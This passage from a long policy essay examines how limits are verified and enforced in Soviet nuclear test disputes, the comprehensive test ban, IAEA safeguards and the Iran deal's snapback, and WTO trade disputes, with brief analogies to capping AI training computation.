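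*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) put the official correction at 0.2 and the real bias at about 0.35 for the Soviet Arctic site and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. Even if the bias was only 0.35 at both sites, a 150-kiloton test would have looked like 240 kilotons with the official correction. Evernden and Marsh could check the bias against surface waves, which run along the earth's crust and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. Uncorrected P waves gave Soviet yields three to four times as large as surface waves did.

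The Reagan administration nevertheless told Congress in 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". It had one argument that did not depend on the bias. The largest explosions at Semipalatinsk had grown markedly about two years after the limit took effect, which suggested that Soviet designers had first tested up to 150 kilotons and then exceeded it.

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), offered a more innocent explanation, that the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan. It also found that a correction below 0.35 put about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests over the limit, and that the same method put about as many American tests over it. Treating such estimates as proof of Soviet cheating would therefore have meant concluding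 that the United States had cheated too.

Scientists who doubted the accusation also disagreed about the yields. With a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh still got an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest Soviet tests, though they thought slight errors in the formula could explain the excess over 150. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues used a bias of only 0.35 and got an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest Semipalatinsk tests, in calculations that OTA reprinted.

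The treaty required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, which would have let seismologists calibrate their formulas and estimate yields more accurately. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and the Senate held back partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, a doubt the data might have reduced. OTA noted that the original protocol gave neither side a way to check the yields the other declared, so the exchange might not have convinced a determined sceptic.

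### Choosing when to accuse

Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the parties agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. They did not specify how many kilotons over the limit would count as slight.

Measurement error was a separate problem. American officials described their error as a "factor of two", meaning that 95 percent of estimates would fall between half the true yield and double it. The table shows what a government can expect if it accuses its rival whenever an estimate exceeds a chosen line, assuming the errors are purely random and follow a bell curve on the magnitude scale.

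| Measurement error | Accuse above | Chance of accusing a compliant 150-kiloton test | Chance of at least one false accusation in 20 such tests | Chance of missing a 300-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 150 kt | 50% | Almost 100% | 2% |
| Factor of 2 | 225 kt | 12% | 92% | 20% |
| Factor of 2 | 300 kt | 2% | 37% | 50% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 225 kt | 0.1% | 2% | 1% |

The 92 percent is OTA's figure, and the others follow from the same assumptions. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a government that wants to catch nearly all large tests will regularly accuse an innocent rival. If it raises the estimated yield at which it alleges a violation, it will make fewer false accusations but miss more real violations. Only better measurement reduces both errors. Governments that agreed to cap training computation would face the same choice if inspectors could only estimate how much computation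 was used.

Repetition makes cheating riskier. A single 300-kiloton test has a one-in-five chance of being measured below a 225-kiloton threshold, but the chance that five such tests would all be measured below it is only about one in 3,000. A wrong bias correction is more dangerous than random scatter because it shifts every estimate in the same direction, and a cheat who knew the other side's estimates ran low could exploit it.

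In 1987 a Defense Department official told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might be as large as 300, "with 95 percent probability". The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought this badly misleading, since a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. It suggested treating an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons as a likely violation, much as police ignore a driver at 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone but ticket one above 65.

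The accuracy that American officials considered adequate also changed. In 1974 they thought a factor of two was good enough to verify the treaty. By the late 1980s they wanted a factor of 1.3, the same accuracy they claimed for a new method the administration was promoting.

### Cables at the test site

That method was CORRTEX. A crew drills a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lowers an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable shortens, which indicates the yield. Foreign technicians must therefore be at the site before the explosion, so CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test elsewhere. At about 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

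OTA concluded that seismology would be as accurate as the cable once the Soviet site had been calibrated. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration preferred the cable because arguing about it delayed a complete test ban. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But he and van der Vink quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that some in government saw the cable's limitations as virtues because they helped delay a ban.

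In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. For the American test, the cable measurements reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140. The State Department declared that the test complied, and it may well have been right, because the cable measurements' stated margin of error allowed for a true yield below 150. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that the method Washington preferred had put an American test over the limit.

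The two governments agreed on new verification protocols in June 1990. Each could measure the other's planned tests above 50 kilotons on site and with seismic stations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. By then the Bush administration had softened the accusation, saying only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate consented unanimously in September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

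### A ban that does not define an explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It does not define a nuclear explosion. American negotiators thought a definition was unnecessary and likely to cause trouble.

Zero is hard to define for experiments that release very little nuclear energy. In a *subcritical* experiment, chemical explosives compress plutonium but the chain reaction dies out. In a *hydronuclear* experiment, the reaction briefly sustains itself but may release less energy than a few pounds of TNT. Early in the talks, the nuclear powers favoured different allowances for such work, from about four pounds for the United States to ten tons for Russia. In 1995 President Clinton proposed zero, and the other nuclear powers eventually accepted it. The United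 States interprets zero as forbidding any self-sustaining chain reaction but permitting subcritical experiments. The treaty's text does not settle the matter if another government reads it differently.

The treaty is not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring facilities. Its staff collect and analyse the data, but governments decide for themselves whether an event breached the treaty.

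In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing the zero-yield standard. When pressed, he said only that Russia was capable of conducting tests with a nuclear yield. Two weeks later his agency stated that Russia had conducted such tests, but it published no evidence. Russian officials denied it, and the CTBTO said that its monitoring network had recorded nothing unusual. That did not rule out a test, because distant stations could not detect a chain reaction with a yield of a few pounds of TNT inside a steel vessel.

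In February 2026 American officials made a more specific charge against China. They said it had carried out a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020 and had tried to hide it by *decoupling*, which means firing a bomb inside a large cavity that muffles the tremor. Their public evidence was a magnitude 2.75 event that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded. China called the charge groundless and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume testing. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that the station had picked up two very small events twelve seconds apart, far below the roughly 500 tons of TNT at which the network can reliably detect a test. He said the data alone could not establish their cause.

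A magnitude of 2.75 cannot establish the yield or even whether the event was nuclear. The Semipalatinsk formula gives a yield of about 5 tons for that magnitude, which is far below the range the formula was designed for. OTA thought that full decoupling could shrink a signal as much as 70 times at low frequencies, in which case the same magnitude would mean about 1,600 tons. China has never let foreign scientists calibrate Lop Nur as the superpowers calibrated their sites in 1988, so both estimates rely on another site's geology. A chemical explosion could also have produced the same magnitude.

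*Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, a German policy paper by Rombach and Wirth, treats the accusation as unconfirmed. In July, the China Daily opinion piece *Holding the line* (2026) marked 30 years of China's testing moratorium by praising the country's restraint and reliability. On 30 September, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, as The Straits Times reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The explosion, in a tunnel, imitated a decoupled test, according to Trevithick (2026) in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

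### Whether zero is easier to check

| Question | 150-kiloton limit | Zero |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Underground weapon tests | Every nuclear explosion, a term without a definition |
| What is measured? | Yield | Whether an event was nuclear |
| How much error is tolerated? | One or two "slight" breaches a year | None |
| Who declares a breach? | Each government for itself | Each government for itself, with data from the CTBTO |
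| What follows from it? | Consultations, or withdrawal | Protests for now; inspections if the treaty enters into force |

For large explosions, a ban on all nuclear tests is much easier to verify than a 150-kiloton limit. Seismologists need to establish only that an explosion was nuclear, not whether its yield was 140 kilotons or 160, so the argument over the bias no longer matters. OTA judged in 1988 that stations outside the Soviet Union could confidently identify nuclear explosions above 10 kilotons, even if the government tried to hide them.

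Below about one or two kilotons, it found no convincing evidence that anyone could reliably tell a muffled nuclear test from small earthquakes and mining blasts. Seismic stations have since improved, and mining blasts turned out to be a smaller problem than seismologists had feared. Khalturin and colleagues found about a hundred times fewer detectable chemical explosions than they had expected from the quantity of explosive in use, largely because miners fire many small charges in sequence. Some tests will still be too small to detect, which is why *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls a verifiable total ban "a contradiction in terms".

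OTA did not go that far. It thought a total ban could be adequately verifiable if its benefits outweighed whatever a cheat might gain from tests too small to detect. Whether they do is a judgment about military value, which seismologists cannot make for a government. The treaty's stronger remedy is an on-site inspection, which might find radioactive traces that distant stations could not. An inspection would need the votes of 30 of the 51 countries on the executive council, which will not exist until the treaty enters into force.

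## Nuclear inspections and the Iran deal: fixed quantities, deadlines and automatic penalties

No inspections have taken place under the test-ban treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organization in Vienna linked to the United Nations, has inspected nuclear plants since the 1960s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept the agency's inspections, known as *safeguards*. The agency's standard agreement with these countries commits it to the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful use. "Timely" and "significant" are legal standards, which the agency replaced with numbers.

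### Eight kilograms and one month

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, or uranium with a high share of the variety called uranium-235. Natural uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium as a gas, a process called *enrichment*. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons designers prefer about 90 percent.

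The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It set this amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* warns against reading these figures as the minimum for a bomb.

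Critics think the significant quantities are far too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, or roughly 1 and 3 kilograms. The boundary at 20 percent enrichment also has the odd effect that a very slight increase can triple the count. A stock of 375 kilograms of uranium at just under 20 percent contains about 75 kilograms of uranium-235 and counts as one significant quantity, but at just over 20 percent it counts as three.

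The agency also fixed how quickly it should notice a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The target is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months if they are still inside used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

These numbers determine how many containers an inspector has to check. Suppose a store holds N containers, and a state would have to empty d of them to obtain a significant quantity. To have a probability p of finding at least one empty container, the inspector must check about

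n = N × (1 − (1 − p)^(1/d)).

If 200 cans hold a kilogram of plutonium each, a state would have to empty eight to take eight kilograms. Inspectors would have to check about 50 cans for a 90 percent chance of catching it, but only six for the 20 percent chance that the agency accepts for some less sensitive items.

By 1991 the agency had compiled a checklist, the Safeguards Criteria, that specified for each type of plant how often inspectors had to visit and what they had to count. Staff checked each year whether inspectors had met these goals. The same rules applied to a reactor in Canada and an identical one in Iraq, so no government could complain of discrimination. Under these rules, a large share of the inspectors went to Canada, Germany and Japan, which had a great deal of nuclear material and aroused little suspicion.

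### What the checklist missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the treaty and passed its inspections. About twice a year inspectors visited its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research complex near Baghdad, and found the fuel where Iraq said it was.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the agency much wider powers, and inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme that employed thousands of people. Iraqi engineers had been enriching uranium with giant electromagnets at undeclared sites. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. When inspectors pursued a convoy carrying the magnets away, Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

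The checklist showed whether declared material was missing, which was a poor proxy for whether Iraq was trying to build a bomb. A cap on training computation would have the same weakness if inspectors visited only the data centres that developers had declared.

### Judging a whole country

In 1997 the agency's board approved a model for an *additional protocol*, an agreement under which a state declares more of its activities and lets inspectors visit places it has not declared. Inspectors can wipe surfaces there and test the cloths for traces of uranium or plutonium. With a protocol in force, the agency may reach the *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. Inspectors cannot establish this by counting, because it requires concluding that there is no secret plant. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in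 2024* reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol in force that year. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For another 61, it concluded only that the declared material remained in peaceful use.

The agency applied the same approach to planning inspections and called it the *state-level concept*. Analysts gather all the information they have about a country, including its declarations, satellite images, trade records and reports from other governments. They list the ways it could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting uranium from a declared store to a hidden enrichment plant, and estimate how long each would take. They then choose inspections to cover the quickest and most plausible routes. Two countries with identical reactors may therefore receive different numbers of visits.

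At International Atomic Energy Agency meetings from 2012, Russia led the opposition to tailoring inspections to each country. Its diplomats argued that uniform criteria had protected states from favouritism, and that officials in Vienna would now decide subjectively which countries deserved more attention. They especially distrusted intelligence from other governments, which might be the inspected country's enemies. Russia itself had little to fear, because recognised nuclear powers are largely exempt from such inspections. But it sells reactors to countries that are not exempt. It also often defended Iran, and the agency's case against Iran relied partly on foreign intelligence.

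The agency replied in a long report to its board in August 2014. It said that the concept gave it no new rights, that inspectors would still verify declared material, and that its staff would assess outside information before relying on it. It also named the six factors that could make one country's inspections differ from another's:

- the type of safeguards agreement in force
- the country's nuclear industry and technical abilities
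- the competence of its own nuclear accounting authority
- the agency's ability to use particular inspection methods there
- the country's cooperation
- the agency's past experience in the country.

The six factors did not include a country's alliances or form of government, which answered part of the objection. But while anyone can look up which agreement a country has signed, "cooperation" is a matter of opinion, and the agency published no formula for combining the factors. Russian diplomats kept complaining about this discretion. Their complaint was fair, though Iraq had received a clean record under the uniform checklist they preferred.

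### The Iran deal's numbers

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others agreed to lift sanctions. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), usually known as the Iran nuclear deal, promises an "exclusively peaceful" programme, but most of its limits are numbers or outright bans:

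- Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years.
- It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, for 15 years.
- It would enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, all at its Natanz plant, for ten years.
- It would keep all nuclear material out of Fordow, its plant inside a mountain, for 15 years.

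The limits on the stockpile's size and enrichment level reinforced each other. Three hundred kilograms of the gas at 3.67 percent contains about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. Even if Iran had enriched the whole stock to weapons grade without losing any, it would not have had enough for one bomb by the agency's standard.

The exemptions required more judgment. Under the deal's full text, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, uranium in finished reactor fuel did not count toward the 300-kilogram limit. For fuel made in Iran, a working group first had to agree that nobody could "readily" turn it back into gas. The group had a year to develop "objective technical criteria" for this. Iran could also keep as much heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors, as it needed, which the text "estimated" at 130 tonnes. The European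 governments later treated this estimate as a maximum.

### Twenty-four days to open a door

After Iraq, negotiators wanted a way into undeclared sites that Iran could not block indefinitely. The deal set a timetable:

1. The agency tells Iran why it suspects a site and asks for an explanation.
2. If the explanation does not satisfy the agency, it requests access in writing. Iran may offer another way to resolve the concern, and the two sides have 14 days to agree.
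3. If they do not agree, the commission that oversees the deal has seven days to decide what Iran must do. Five of its eight members are enough.
4. Iran has three days to comply.

The commission's eight members were Iran, the six powers and the European Union, so the United States and the Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China. The superpowers never allowed such deciding votes in the joint commissions of their own arms treaties. Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site. This worry was stronger for work on explosives or computer models than for work with uranium, which leaves traces that are very hard to remove.

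The procedure had two weaknesses. The clock started only with the written request, and the text set no deadline for the exchange of explanations that came first. Reaching a majority also depended on who remained in the deal. After the United States withdrew in 2018, the Western members had four votes and still needed five.

In early 2020 Iran refused the agency access to two old sites. The agency pressed its request under its ordinary agreements with Iran instead of using the deal's timetable. Inspectors got in about seven months after they asked.

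### Turning the veto around

Most sanctions depend on the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto a resolution. The American and European negotiators feared that Russia or China would protect Iran if it cheated. The deal's answer was a procedure known as *snapback*:

1. A participant complains to the joint commission, which has 15 days to settle the matter.
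2. Foreign ministers may take another 15 days. During the same period, an advisory board of three people may give an opinion that binds nobody.
3. The commission has five more days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the complaint remains unresolved, and the complaining participant "deems the issue to constitute significant non-performance", it may notify the Security Council.
5. Within 30 days the Council votes on a resolution to *continue* the lifting of sanctions. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
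6. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, its six earlier resolutions against Iran apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto. Russia could veto an ordinary resolution to impose sanctions on Iran. Under snapback, however, the Council would vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a Russian veto would only help to bring the sanctions back. To keep the relief in place, Russia would need nine votes for it and no veto from the Western permanent members. Britain or France could therefore make the complaint and then veto continued relief, guaranteeing that the sanctions returned.

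The deal uses the term "significant non-performance" but never defines it. The negotiators did not need to agree on a meaning, because the procedure depended on whether a participant had sent a letter saying it believed such a breach had occurred. The accuser therefore decided whether the standard had been met.

| Question | IAEA checklist | State-level concept | Iran deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Declared nuclear material | All nuclear activity in a country | Listed Iranian equipment, material and research |
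| What is measured? | Missing material, in significant quantities | Whether everything is peaceful, which has no unit | Kilograms, percentages and centrifuges |
| How much error is tolerated? | A stated chance of missing a diversion | No stated margin | None in most limits, but snapback requires a "significant" breach |
| Who declares a breach? | The agency's board, by vote | The agency's board, by vote | Any participant, by letter |
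| What follows from it? | A report to the Security Council, where a veto can block action | The same | UN sanctions return unless the Council votes otherwise |

### The trigger and the return of sanctions

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. A year later Iran announced that it would stop keeping some of its commitments. It relied on the deal's text, which records Iran's statement that it would treat reimposed sanctions as grounds to stop performing "in whole or in part".

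In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to use snapback. Resolution 2231 still listed the United States as a participant, and the administration argued that this gave it the right to do so. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members replied that a country that had left the deal could not invoke snapback, and the Council disregarded the attempt.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) waited until 2025. Resolution 2231 and its snapback provision would expire on 18 October. The E3 offered to extend the deadline if Iran returned to negotiations, complied with its safeguards obligations and addressed their concerns about its highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. Meanwhile, in June, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

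On 28 August the three governments notified the Council. The E3's *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025) used agency reports to compare Iran's conduct with the deal's numerical limits. By May 2025 Iran's uranium stockpile was at least 28 times the limit and included uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for more than nine significant quantities. Iran had also resumed enrichment at Fordow and ended the inspections that the deal required.

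On 19 September the Council voted on continuing the relief, with four members in favour and nine against, so the resolution would have failed even without vetoes. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which also failed. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, and the UN Secretariat put its Iran sanctions list back online, according to the United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)*.

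### What the automatic penalty settled

Nobody seriously disputed that Iran had exceeded the limits on enrichment and uranium. Iran had announced many of the steps in advance, and inspectors had measured the results. The Soviet test cases, by contrast, had led to years of argument about whether any limit had been exceeded.

The dispute was instead about whether Iran had an excuse. The E3 considered enrichment to 60 percent a breach, while Iran considered it a permitted response to an American breach. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Letter dated 29 August 2025* (2025) took Iran's side and blamed the Americans and Europeans for the deal's collapse. The deal had no judge who could rule on Iran's defence, and under snapback the party invoking it did not have to answer that defence.

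Opponents also disputed the E3's right to use the procedure. Iran maintained that the E3 had lost their legal standing, and Russia argued that they had forfeited it by breaking their own promises, including by keeping sanctions they were due to lift on 18 October 2023. This resembled the objection that had defeated the American attempt in 2020, but it was weaker because the E3 had never left the deal. It also relied on a principle the text does not state, that a participant in breach cannot accuse another.

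The parties disagreed even about whether anyone had started the dispute process. The E3 said they had done so on 14 January 2020, and that the deal's coordinator had acknowledged this the same day. They also said that the participants had agreed to extend the timetable, and that the joint commission had met the following month as a follow-up. Russia said that nobody had activated the process and that the commission had never met to consider the complaint. The E3's documents make their account more convincing, but a state that wanted to reject the result had a procedural reason to do so. Britain's representative told the Council that the only requirement was a notification by a participant that "believes" there has been significant non-performance, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. Her reading fits the wording of the Council's resolution, but the deal itself puts the notification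 at the end of the dispute process.

Automatic penalties also left the Europeans a great deal of discretion over timing. Iran exceeded the uranium limit in 2019, but they didn't trigger the penalties until six years later. One reason to wait was that the only UN penalty available was the return of all six resolutions, and Iran had warned that it would then abandon its commitments altogether. In February 2020, for example, Iran had 132.7 tonnes of heavy water, 2 percent over the 130-tonne limit. A penalty that severe is hard to use against such small breaches, so a party can exceed its limits gradually.

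Finally, under snapback no veto could stop sanctions from returning, but vetoes could still obstruct their enforcement. The restored resolutions provided for a panel of experts to report on violations. The Council had to approve the panel's members by consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*), and it never did. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed the panel's renewal, which eleven members had supported. Russia's delegation argued that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025, taking the subject off the Council's agenda (Anadolu, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). Britain holds that the resolution remains in force.

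The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reported that one possible replacement was a monitoring team that includes the United States and the E3, modeled on the one formed after Russia vetoed the North Korea panel in 2024. Iran's accusers would then supply the evidence of violations, giving Russia and China an easy reason to dismiss it.

When the agency reports a state to the Security Council, a permanent member can still veto action against that state. On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran for breaching its safeguards obligations. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the decision had no legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).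 Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that observers regarded the referral as largely symbolic.

Inspectors have not been able to check Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025. The last figure the agency gave was 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, or about ten significant quantities. Iran says that military strikes, which resumed in a new war in February 2026, have made safe access to the bombed sites impossible, and that it would accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

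## Trade agreements: numbers, scientific evidence and the blocked appeals body

Governments kept the final decision in the arms treaties, but in trade disputes they gave it to judges for almost 25 years. The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, has more than 160 members and administers agreements on how they may treat each other's exports. A government that thinks another has broken those agreements can take its complaint to a panel, usually of three trade specialists. Until 2019 the loser could appeal to a standing court of seven judges, the Appellate Body.

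### Ceilings and reasons

The clearest WTO obligations are tariff ceilings. Each member's schedule lists the highest tariff it may charge on each of thousands of products. The American ceiling on passenger cars, for example, is 2.5 percent. If an importer's customs bill shows 10 percent, the United States has exceeded its ceiling, and its reasons matter only if it claims an exception.

Even a tariff ceiling depends on how goods are classified. In 2002 European officials reclassified lightly salted frozen chicken from Brazil and Thailand as frozen chicken rather than salted meat. Salted meat had a ceiling of 15.4 percent, while frozen chicken faced a much higher duty of about one euro per kilogram. The Europeans argued that "salted" meant salted enough to preserve the meat. WTO judges did not reject this definition until 2005.

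A government can also keep a tariff low but exclude foreign goods by other means, such as declaring them unsafe. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health therefore allows trade restrictions only as far as they are "necessary" to protect life or health, and requires governments to have scientific evidence for them. These are legal standards, so a customs bill cannot show whether a government has breached them.

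*Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts* (Horn, Maggi and Staiger, 2010) argues that trade agreements concentrate on tariffs because precise rules for domestic policy would have cost more to write. Governments are tempted to shift costs onto foreigners, and a tariff is the most direct way to do it, so negotiators gain most by capping tariffs first. A ceiling works better than a fixed rate because a government that wants to charge less harms no exporter. Leaving domestic policy out of the agreement may therefore be sensible, but it becomes less so as trade grows and each use of domestic policy to evade the caps does more damage.

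### Beef and the meaning of "based on"

Farmers in North America give cattle growth hormones to fatten them faster. The European Communities, now the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with six of these hormones, and from 1989 the ban kept out most American beef. The United States and Canada complained to the WTO in 1996. They pointed out that the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international body that sets food standards, had found five of the six hormones safe when used properly. Codex's member governments had decided that scientific question by a vote of 33 to 29, with seven abstentions.

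In August 1997 the panel found three violations. According to a University of Reading summary, the Europeans had not based the ban on a risk assessment, had regulated similar risks inconsistently, and had departed from the Codex standards, which the panel treated as mandatory. The WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) rejected the second and third findings but upheld the first, so the Europeans still lost.

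The Appellate Body let governments choose their own level of protection, even zero risk. A government did not have to show that the risk exceeded any minimum size or express it as a number, and it could follow a respectable minority of scientists. But the ban had to have a "rational relationship" to an assessment of the risk. The European studies showed a general cancer risk from these hormones, but they did not examine the risk the ban addressed, which came from residues in meat from treated cattle.

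One scientist who advised the panel did give a figure for meat. He said that about 110,000 of every million women would develop breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating beef from cattle treated correctly with hormones. The judges gave this little weight because it did not come from his own studies of hormone residues in meat. The Europeans also argued that farmers might give cattle too high a dose. The judges accepted that a government could consider misuse, but found that the Europeans had not properly assessed it.

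Informed people could disagree with each of these decisions. A judge who cared more about precaution could have accepted one extra cancer per million as a sufficient reason, and a stricter judge could have refused to consider minority scientific views.

The Europeans kept the ban. In 1999 WTO arbitrators let the United States retaliate against $116.8 million of European exports a year, after the Americans had claimed $202 million. The arbitrators allowed Canada 11.3 million Canadian dollars. To set these amounts, they had to estimate how much beef North Americans would have sold to Europe without the ban. The United States then put tariffs of 100 percent on products such as Roquefort cheese and truffles.

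The fixed penalty let both sides tolerate the breach. The Europeans lost exports but kept their ban, and the rest of the trading system carried on. The scientific argument continued, however. In 2003 the Europeans passed a new law, supported by new studies, and said that they now complied. The Americans disagreed and continued to retaliate. In the WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations* (2008), the judges found that the panel in this second case had compromised its fairness by consulting two experts who had worked on the international assessments the Europeans were challenging. The judges could not determine whether the new law complied. The following year the Europeans agreed to admit more hormone-free beef and the Americans agreed to reduce their retaliation, but the ban remained in place.

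### How Washington stopped the appeals

Under the trade rules that preceded the WTO, a losing government could block the ruling against it. The WTO's founders reversed this, so that a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, opposed it. But appointing judges still required every member's consent, so a single government could block an appointment.

American complaints about the Appellate Body grew out of disputes over *zeroing*, a way of calculating penalties on foreign companies that sell abroad for less than they charge at home. Suppose a company charges $100 at home and makes two sales in the United States, at $90 and $110. Its average American price equals its home price. But American officials counted the underpricing on the second sale as zero instead of minus $10. That left $10 of underpricing on $200 of sales, which led to a 5 percent penalty.

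The relevant agreement required a "fair comparison" of prices and did not mention zeroing. It also required panels to accept a national authority's reading of the text if that was one of several permissible readings. The Appellate Body nevertheless ruled against zeroing repeatedly. American officials argued that their negotiators had never accepted a ban on zeroing and that the judges had invented one, although WTO rules forbid rulings that add to members' obligations. They also objected that the judges missed their 90-day deadline, treated their own past rulings as precedent, and kept hearing cases after their terms had ended.

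The objection on zeroing was serious because the agreement did ask judges to defer. Defenders of the Appellate Body replied that "fair" has no definite meaning until someone interprets it, and that three-quarters of the members could have adopted a different interpretation if they thought the judges were wrong.

In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for a South Korean judge, citing his rulings. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. Appeals stopped on 10 December 2019, when the terms of two of the last three judges expired, because three judges have to hear each appeal. The Biden and second Trump administrations have continued the blockade. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed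 by the United States* (2026), the American delegation refused again and cited 56 examples of judicial overreach between 2000 and 2019.

Panels still hear complaints, but a government that loses can appeal to the empty court, and the ruling then never takes effect. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing to the European Union over its ban on exports of nickel ore. Members have found partial substitutes:

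- The European Union, China, Japan, Brazil, Canada and others have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators. The United States has not joined.
- Some governments bargain over a panel's report before it takes effect. China and Türkiye have repeatedly postponed the adoption of a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric cars.
- Members are discussing wider reform, though Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) found the talks full of ideas and short of any prospect of agreement.

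The loss of the appeals body has weakened the numerical rules as well as the vague ones. At the same November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on extra American duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent, which would take many products well over their tariff ceilings. The United States replied that the duties addressed longstanding concerns about Brazilian policies. It could block Brazil's first request for a panel but cannot block a second. If Brazil then wins, the United States can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the appeals body has no members to hear the case.

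### Who decides what security requires

The main trade agreement has a security exception that lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials or the arms trade, or is taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long held that the words "which it considers" apply to the whole clause. On that reading, invoking the exception is a sufficient defence to a complaint, and a panel can only record that the government has invoked it.

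A panel first ruled on this in 2019, after Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. Russia argued that the panel could not review its decision, and the United States agreed. The panel rejected the argument because the list of circumstances would serve no purpose if governments could decide for themselves whether those circumstances existed. Panels could therefore decide whether there was an emergency. A government could decide what its essential interests were and which measures were necessary, as long as it acted in good faith and the measures had some plausible connection to the emergency. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine after 2014 plainly met that test.

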